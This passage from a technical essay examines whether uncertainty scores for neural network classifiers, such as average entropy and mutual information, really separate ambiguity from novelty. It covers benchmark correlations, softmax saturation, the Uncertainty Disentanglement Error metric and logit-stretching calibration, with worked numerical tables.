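The estimate could also be too high. If disagreement between networks responds to ambiguity when it should not, some of the 0.45 comes from entanglement and is avoidable. Labels can lower the figure and entanglement can raise it, so 0.45 is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

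The answer also depends on what counts as epistemic uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues computed the bias from the human labels, and its rank correlation with label entropy was 0.45 to 0.52 on ImageNet and above 0.59 on CIFAR-10. They see the CIFAR-10 figure as a fundamental limit on separating the bias from label entropy. Regret includes the bias, and Paplhám and colleagues found a typical correlation of 0.87 between regret and vote entropy on the same CIFAR-10 votes. If epistemic uncertainty means everything a better network could fix, the inevitable correlation on CIFAR-10 may be much higher than 0.39.

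#### Adding epistemic uncertainty

Clean test photographs resemble the training data, so epistemic uncertainty may vary too little among them for MI to differ much from average entropy. Mucsányi and colleagues checked this by also testing on corrupted photographs at severities one and two, both mixed with clean ones and alone. On ImageNet, the correlations between average entropy and MI fell only slightly. On CIFAR-10 they did not fall, and the correlation for the shallow ensemble, which had been the lowest on clean images, rose.

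The check makes it less likely that clean data caused the high correlations. But damage that makes images more ambiguous would raise both true uncertainties, so even perfect scores could stay strongly correlated. New classes of object would have been a better addition, because an unfamiliar subject doesn't make a photograph blurrier. Directly comparing ambiguous photographs of familiar classes with photographs of new classes would be more informative still.

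### A pair with a low correlation

A more promising pair in the benchmark was the Mahalanobis score and the plain network's uncertainty, which had a rank correlation of only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend building on such pairs, with a separate specialized estimator for each kind of uncertainty. They suspect that the correlation is low because the two scores come from different parts of the network. The Mahalanobis score uses the features of several layers, whereas average entropy and MI both come from the same set of outputs. DDU also takes its two scores from different parts of the network.

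A low correlation between two uncertainty scores is weak evidence that they measure ambiguity and novelty separately. A random number for each image would have a correlation near 0 with any score and would measure nothing. Two scores can also be uncorrelated when each depends on both ambiguity and novelty. For example, if four images cover the four combinations of ambiguity and novelty, each coded as 0 or 1, then ambiguity plus novelty is uncorrelated with ambiguity minus novelty.

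| Image | Ambiguity | Novelty | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and familiar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Novel | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Ambiguous and novel | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The correlation between the two scores is exactly 0, but both respond to ambiguity and novelty. The first measures total uncertainty, so it doesn't distinguish the ambiguous image from the novel one.

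Mucsányi and colleagues guard against this by defining disentanglement in terms of the true uncertainties. Two scores are disentangled if they are both *decorrelated* and *well-performing*. They are decorrelated if the ambiguity score has a low rank correlation with true epistemic uncertainty and the novelty score has a low rank correlation with true aleatoric uncertainty. They are well-performing if each has a high rank correlation with the uncertainty it is meant to measure.

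The benchmark defines true epistemic uncertainty as the variation in a network's prediction when the training set changes, measured by the Bregman divergence from the central prediction. Computing this would require training many networks, each on a fresh sample of data, so the benchmark uses the detection of damaged photographs as a substitute.

| Condition | Result for Mahalanobis and the plain network |
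|---|---|
| The ambiguity score follows true ambiguity | Moderately; the plain network is in the group from 0.37 to 0.46 |
| The novelty score follows true epistemic uncertainty | Best on damage at severity two, below the plain network at four and five |
| The ambiguity score ignores epistemic uncertainty | No; the plain network's AUROC on damage is at least 0.675 |
| The novelty score ignores ambiguity | Yes; its correlation with human disagreement is near zero |

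The figure in the third row follows from DDU having the lowest AUROC of all the methods. If damage adds real ambiguity, this failure may be less of a fault in the plain network. The second row shows the more serious weakness, because a novelty detector that works best on the kind of damage it was trained on may not help with anything else. The pair is a reasonable direction for further work, but it does not yet meet the definition.

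#### When a high correlation is not a failure

The definition might also reject perfect scores as insufficiently decorrelated. If the true uncertainties have a correlation of 0.45, a perfect ambiguity score has the same correlation with true epistemic uncertainty. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024), a direct reply to the benchmark, argues that a correlation between two scores is therefore the wrong test. It keeps the requirement that each score follow its own target, but requires a score to ignore the other source only where the two true uncertainties are unrelated.

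Their theorem states that valid scores must correlate if the true uncertainties do. This is true of perfect scores, which have the same correlation as the true uncertainties, but not necessarily of imperfect ones. If each score has a correlation of 0.9 with its target and the targets have a correlation of 0.45, the correlation between the scores could be as low as −0.42. The objection is still partly useful, because interpreting the 0.78 requires a reliable figure for the true correlation, and the benchmark's 0.45 is doubtful.

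De Jong and colleagues avoid the problem by changing one source of uncertainty at a time. They vary the size of the training set to change epistemic uncertainty, and they shuffle a growing share of the training labels to change aleatoric uncertainty. For each condition, they average the two scores over the test set and correlate these averages with the classifier's error rate. The table gives the results for an ensemble they trained from scratch on ImageNet. It shows absolute values for the two correlations that should be 0.

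| Score | Correlation when the labels get noisier | Correlation when the training set shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.999 (ideal: 1) | 0.947 (ideal: 0) |
| MI | 0.015 (ideal: 0) | 0.974 (ideal: 1) |

By this test, MI separates the two sources of uncertainty almost perfectly, and only average entropy mixes them. Mucsányi and colleagues saw similar mixing on CIFAR-10. When they increased the training set from 10% to 100% of the images, the ensemble's MI fell from 0.161 to 0.037, as it should, but its average entropy also fell, from 0.235 to 0.084.

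The good result for MI is compatible with the correlations over individual images. Suppose MI equals k times the average entropy on every image, where k depends only on the training set. More data lowers k and leaves the average entropy unchanged, while noisier labels raise the average entropy and lower k in proportion, so MI stays the same. The averages over all images then behave ideally in both experiments, but within any one ensemble the two scores rank the images in the same order, so together they could not distinguish an ambiguous photograph from a novel one.

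De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good behaviour over a whole dataset doesn't guarantee good behaviour on individual images. They trained their ensemble from scratch, while the benchmark used fine-tuned networks, so the two studies differ in both networks and test.

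## Why the two estimates rise and fall together

Average entropy and MI rank ImageNet photographs in much the same order for every distributional method that Mucsányi and colleagues tested. The photographs may explain part of the agreement. Another part comes from calculating both estimates from the same output probabilities, which barely change once a network is confident.

### Constant disagreement, shrinking scores

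A network's *logits* are the raw outputs that it feeds into its softmax. With two classes, only the difference z between the logits matters, and the softmax turns it into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for the first class. Suppose two networks have differences of m + 1 and m − 1 for an image. These values are always 2 apart, and m measures how far their average is from an even split.

| m | Probabilities of the first class | Average entropy (aleatoric part) | MI (epistemic part) |
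|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.582 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.982 and 0.881 | 0.228 | 0.022 |
| 6 | 0.999 and 0.993 | 0.024 | 0.001 |

The logits disagree equally in all three rows, yet MI falls by a factor of about 90. Average entropy falls too, so the three images rank in the same order on both scores.

The cause is the shape of the softmax. If the probability is p, a small change in z changes it by p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.0025 at m = 6, so a confident network's probability hardly responds to its logits. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, derive an approximation that shows what this does to MI. For each class, they divide the variance of its probability across the networks by twice its average probability, and the sum over the classes is close to MI. For two classes and logit differences of m + d and m − d, the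 variance is about (p(1 − p)d)², and the sum simplifies to

MI ≈ ½ · p(1 − p) · d².

With d = 1 this gives 0.125, 0.023 and 0.001, close to the values in the table. MI is therefore roughly the squared disagreement between the logits, multiplied by a factor that behaves like an ambiguity score, since p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1.

To reach the MI of the first row, the networks at m = 6 would need logit differences of about 11.1 and 0.9, a disagreement five times as large. This would also raise their average entropy from 0.02 to 0.30, because one of the two networks would be near an even split.

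Toure and Stephens propose keeping the terms of their sum separate, as one epistemic score per class. They point out that the variance of a probability with average μ cannot exceed μ(1 − μ), which is about 0.01 for a class with an average probability of 0.01, however much the logits differ. Dividing the variance by 2μ raises that limit to nearly 0.5, which helps when a few networks are sure of a rare class and the rest rule it out. The two estimates still rise and fall together in the example, where the score of the less likely class falls from 0.053 at m = 0 to 0.001 at m = 6.

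Whether the fall in MI is a mistake depends on what MI is used for. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.993 lead to the same decision and almost the same expected loss, so a small MI is correct as an estimate of regret. But if the image is a shoe and the classes are digits, the disagreement between the logits may have been the only sign that the predictions were guesses, and the softmax has nearly removed it.

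### The limit on total entropy

A second effect pushes the two scores in opposite directions, because average entropy and MI together cannot exceed ln K for K classes. The image at m = 0 is already at this limit, since 0.582 + 0.111 = 0.693 = ln 2. If the average logit difference stays at 0 and only the disagreement grows, MI rises and average entropy falls by the same amount.

| Logit differences of the two networks | Average entropy | MI |
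|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.582 | 0.111 |
| 3 and −3 | 0.191 | 0.502 |

Here the two scores rank the images in exactly opposite orders. The correlation is positive when the images in a test set differ mainly in how close they are to the border between classes, and negative when the networks' average prediction is evenly split for every image and the images differ in how much the networks disagree. Ordinary test sets are more like the first case, since networks classify most of the images confidently. The benchmark's CIFAR-10 ensembles had an average entropy of 0.235 or less, far below the maximum of 2.303 for ten classes.

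The limit matters more for novel inputs that a network finds ambiguous. De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) give an example in *How disentangled are your classification uncertainties?*, the first version of their reply to the benchmark. They trained a small network with dropout to separate two classes of artificial points in the plane, which overlap increasingly towards the right. MI was high in the empty region to the left of the data but not in the one to the right, although both are equally unfamiliar. On the right the predictions were close to an even split, which left no room for high MI.

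### Objections to the entropy decomposition

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* criticizes both the measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and the practice of adding them. By De Jong and colleagues' summary, its main argument about the sum is that if total uncertainty has a maximum and the aleatoric part reaches it, the epistemic part must be zero, however little the model knows.

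The paper also lists axioms that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should satisfy, and MI breaks some of them. One is that the measure should not change when all the predictions shift by the same amount. Suppose two networks assign probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 to a class, for an MI of 0.020. If both probabilities rise by 0.39, to 0.79 and 0.99, MI triples to 0.062.

Toure and Stephens, whose approximation breaks the same axiom, defend this by arguing that a score that ignored the average probability would vanish for rare classes, which are often the ones that matter in medicine. In the shifted case, the networks give the other class probabilities of 21% and 1%. If that class is a dangerous disease, this disagreement is more worrying than one between 60% and 40%.

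MI seems too high near certainty under the axiom but too low in the logit example, because the two measure disagreement in different units. In probabilities, the two networks disagree equally before and after the shift. In logits, the gap between them grows from 0.8 to 3.3, and the earlier example showed that MI shrinks near certainty when that gap stays fixed. No score can stay constant both when the probability gap is fixed and when the logit gap is fixed, so a critic of MI first has to specify which units to use.

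### What a correlation over natural images leaves open

The two scores could correlate highly on ordinary photographs for several reasons. The networks may really have learned least about the ambiguous photographs, as the benchmark paper argues for part of its result. The softmax may shrink both scores on every confident prediction. Or the networks may have learned such similar functions that their predictions differ only on borderline cases. Valdenegro-Toro had already reported interactions between the two scores in 2022, but de Jong and colleagues note that those results could not show whether the decomposition or the data caused the interactions.

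The correlation doesn't prove that the second score is useless, either. Suppose MI is a small share of predictive entropy, and this share is unrelated to the size of the entropy, so it could be a separate signal. Suppose also that the entropy typically varies by a factor of 7 in either direction across the images and the share by a factor of 2.7, with both following bell curves on a logarithmic scale. MI and predictive entropy then have a rank correlation of about 0.89. Since MI is a small part of predictive entropy, its correlation with average entropy is about as high. In a benchmark, this would look like near-total entanglement, though dividing MI by predictive entropy would recover the separate signal. In the logit example, however, the division wouldn't recover the constant disagreement, because MI's share falls from 16% to 5%.

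Testing each score only on its own task has the opposite weakness, since it can miss a model's failure to separate the two uncertainties. De Jong and colleagues describe a model that reports total uncertainty as both its aleatoric and its epistemic score. If the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are independent and have equal variance, the total has a correlation of 0.71 with each, so both scores would look fairly good. Changing one source of uncertainty while holding the other fixed exposes the failure.

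### Changing one source at a time

De Jong and colleagues make two such changes, shrinking the training set or shuffling some of the training labels, as in their ImageNet test. On smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10, they use as little as 1% of the training images.

Their metric, the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error (UDE), takes the four correlations ρ between the scores and the error rate and averages their distances from the ideal:

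UDE = ¼ · ( |ρ(AE, noise) − 1| + |ρ(MI, size) − 1| + |ρ(AE, size)| + |ρ(MI, noise)| ),

where AE is average entropy. A perfect pair scores 0. A model that reports a perfect total under both names scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, and so does a pair of scores that never respond to anything, with (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4. A UDE of around 0.5 is therefore what a worthless method gets.

The table shows the four correlations on CIFAR-10 for small convolutional networks trained from scratch. DropConnect switches off random weights instead of whole units, and Flipout places a normal distribution over a layer's weights.

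| Method | AE, noisier labels (ideal 1) | MI, noisier labels (ideal 0) | AE, less data (ideal 0) | MI, less data (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten | 0.927 | 0.312 | −0.902 | 0.958 |
| Dropout | 0.933 | 0.266 | −0.876 | 0.994 |
| DropConnect | 0.981 | 0.486 | −0.728 | 0.917 |
| Flipout | 0.585 | 0.484 | 0.130 | 0.899 |

Each score mostly follows its own source of uncertainty but also responds to the other. Averaged over CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, a set of wine measurements and a set of brain recordings, the UDE ranged from 0.363 for Flipout to 0.460 for dropout, only slightly better than a worthless method would score. The target of 0 for MI under noisier labels is a little too strict, because a network needs more examples to learn the class probabilities when labels are noisy, and de Jong and colleagues allow for a slight rise in MI.

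They also tested a rival to the entropy decomposition, the *Gaussian logits* approach, in which each network predicts a mean and a variance for every logit. The average of the predicted variances represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the predicted means epistemic uncertainty. To score either one, the program draws logits from a Gaussian with that variance, averages the resulting probabilities and takes the entropy of the result. The average UDE was between 0.507 and 0.729, so the approach did no better than a worthless method.

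The formula suggests that the two scores rise and fall together because they use the same mean logits. For two classes with equal mean logits, both scores equal 0.693 whatever the two variances are. Separating the sources of uncertainty in the logits achieves little if both scores are then entropies computed from a shared prediction. As the labels became noisier on CIFAR-10, the ensemble's epistemic score had a correlation of 0.996 with the error rate, compared with 0.312 for MI.

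#### Training length and pretraining

The correlation of −0.902 for the ensemble means that average entropy rose as the training set grew, while MI fell. Mucsányi and colleagues saw average entropy fall on the same dataset. De Jong and colleagues suggest that a high MI leaves less room for average entropy when data are scarce. Another possible cause is the training schedule. De Jong and colleagues kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so a dropout network with 1% of the images trained for 10,000 epochs instead of 100. It could easily memorize so few images and then be overconfident on new ones.

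They chose this schedule because networks trained on few examples for few passes underfit, which made average entropy too high. The length of training alone can thus raise or lower the aleatoric score, even when the ambiguity of the images hasn't changed.

Pretraining matters even more. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as an ensemble. MI was tiny, probably because the copies started from the same weights and stayed close together. The two correlations that should be 0 were 0.904 and 0.985 (the paper's text and table disagree about which is which). The UDE was 0.545, compared with 0.332 for an ensemble trained from scratch, and was worse than that of a model that reports its total uncertainty as both estimates.

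The benchmark's ImageNet methods also started from a single pretrained network. But pretraining can't be the main cause of the benchmark's high correlations, because its CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch and their correlations were mostly higher.

Toure and Stephens also added noise to labels. When they trained the whole Bayesian network from scratch, the sum of their per-class scores responded less to the noise than MI did. With a pretrained network, both measures did much worse. Toure and Stephens conclude that how a model represents uncertainty about its weights matters at least as much as the formula that turns that uncertainty into a score.

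#### Novel classes and small samples

De Jong and colleagues also left out one class during training and tested whether each score was higher for images of that class. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.689 for the ensemble's average entropy and 0.701 for its MI. Averaged over the four datasets, the AUROCs were 0.743 and 0.741, so neither score was clearly better at detecting a new class.

The first version of the paper presents this test as one of three main experiments. Later versions move it to an appendix and leave it out of the UDE because the two scores behave so similarly and the networks probably map the new class onto the features of the old ones. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't justify leaving the test out, since a measure of disentanglement should penalize two scores that can't be told apart on novel inputs. Without the test, a low UDE is no evidence that the scores are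 disentangled on novel classes.

The small number of conditions also limits the results. On ImageNet, where retraining takes a lot of compute, the correlations come from one run at four training sizes and four noise levels. With only four points, the sample correlation between two independent, normally distributed quantities is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The correlation of 0.015 between MI and label noise on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that label noise doesn't affect MI. A correlation near 0 could also occur if MI rose and then fell as the noise increased.

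#### Subsets of Dirty-MNIST

Mukhoti and colleagues ran their training-size test on Dirty-MNIST as well as on CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-18s with spectral normalization, and ensembles of five networks, on the same 1%, 2% and 10% subsets of Dirty-MNIST.

| Share of Dirty-MNIST | Softmax entropy, test average | MI, test average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.741 | 0.048 |
| 2% | 0.658 | 0.045 |
| 10% | 0.830 | 0.029 |

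Mutual information fell by 40%, as an epistemic score should. Mukhoti and colleagues say that softmax entropy stayed roughly the same, but this understates the variation, since its highest value is 26% above its lowest. Softmax entropy doesn't consistently rise or fall, though three values are hardly enough to show a trend.

They also report correlations across the rows: −0.80 between softmax entropy and MI, and 0.81 between MI and the negative log of the feature density. Neither means much with three points, because two independent sets of three numbers drawn from normal distributions have a correlation beyond ±0.8 about 41% of the time. The CIFAR-10 correlations, 0.57 and 0.96, also rest on three rows. The fall in MI is the more useful result, and it appears on both datasets.

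A stable entropy could still be wrong. In the paper's even mix of clean and ambiguous digits, the labels' entropy averages at most about 0.53, because 43% of the ambiguous test images have an entropy below 0.341 and none exceeds 1.6. If Mukhoti and colleagues used that mix, all three networks overstated the images' ambiguity, and the one with the most data overstated it most.

### Proposals for dealing with the overlap

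#### Stretching the disagreement before the softmax

One response is to keep the two parts and repair them after training. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, do this with two constants, c₁ and c₂. If f is one network's logits for an input and f̄ is the ensemble's average, the new logits are

(f̄ + c₂ · (f − f̄)) / c₁.

A c₁ above 1 makes every network less confident, which mainly raises the aleatoric part. A c₂ above 1 pushes the networks further apart without moving their average, which mainly raises the epistemic part. A search finds the c₁ and c₂ that give the lowest cross-entropy loss on a separate set of labelled examples.

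The stretching happens before the softmax, so it can change the order of the images. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, the two networks from the start of this section have logit differences of m + 3 and m − 3.

| m | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.191 | 0.502 |
| 3 | 0.355 | 0.208 |
| 6 | 0.096 | 0.016 |

Average entropy is now highest for the middle image and MI is highest for the first, so the two scores no longer agree. In their segmentation study, Christensen and colleagues tried multiplying MI by a constant afterwards, but this cannot create such a disagreement because it leaves the images in the same order by MI.

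Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text-classification tasks with ensembles of fine-tuned language models. They report losses up to 15% lower than with existing calibration methods. An ensemble of five networks with JUCAL sometimes beat ensembles of up to 50 networks that used a single temperature. They describe the paper as a preliminary version of a continuing project.

These results concern the quality of the combined prediction. The loss depends only on the averaged probabilities, so it is the same whether the networks agree on even odds or are certain of opposite classes. The search can find a good c₂ only because disagreement varies from one input to another. The examples used for the search come from familiar data, and a stretch that suits them may not suit novel inputs. If all the networks give a shoe the same logits, their disagreement is still zero after stretching.

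#### Two scores from different parts of the network

Mucsányi and colleagues prefer a separate estimator for each task. This makes mathematical sense because a feature density is computed without the softmax, so neither saturation nor the ln K limit ties it to the entropy. The two can still be correlated for other reasons, for instance if ambiguous images lie between the class clusters.

Separate scores are harder to combine. Average entropy and MI are in the same units and add up to the predictive entropy, whereas a log density of −1,279 and an entropy of 0.83 have no meaningful sum. Anyone who needs one number to decide which answers to trust has to learn a rule for combining the scores. The UDE also doesn't suit such a pair, because it assumes that each score is linearly related to the error rate. De Jong and colleagues suggest using rank correlation instead.

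#### Whether to keep the two labels

The third response is to doubt that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have fixed meanings. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that experts define the terms differently, citing a 2025 position paper by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, who want researchers to rethink how they measure uncertainty for language-model agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks step by step).

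Errors that all the networks in an ensemble share don't count as epistemic uncertainty if the term means how much predictions vary between trained networks, but they do count if it means how far predictions are from the true odds, as de Jong and colleagues define it.

The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty also depends on the information a model receives. Heiss and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area alone. Many houses that match on both have different outcomes, so the uncertainty looks irreducible until someone adds the location. Similarly, if a user's request has two meanings, an agent can find out which one the user intended by asking, but not from more training examples.

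This weakens the usual practical argument for separating the two. That argument says a system should pass an input with high epistemic uncertainty to a better model or a person, but decline to answer when the uncertainty is aleatoric, because nobody could do better. De Jong and colleagues warn that a system's users often know things the model does not. A doctor who knows the patient's history may easily interpret a scan that the network correctly flags as ambiguous.

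The labels still make sense if the inputs and the source of the data are fixed. They then distinguish cases where more examples would help from cases where each example needs more information. Changing the size of the training set directly tests whether more examples would help. Outside such a setting, anyone who uses the labels has to say what information counts as available and whether epistemic uncertainty includes the errors that all the networks share.
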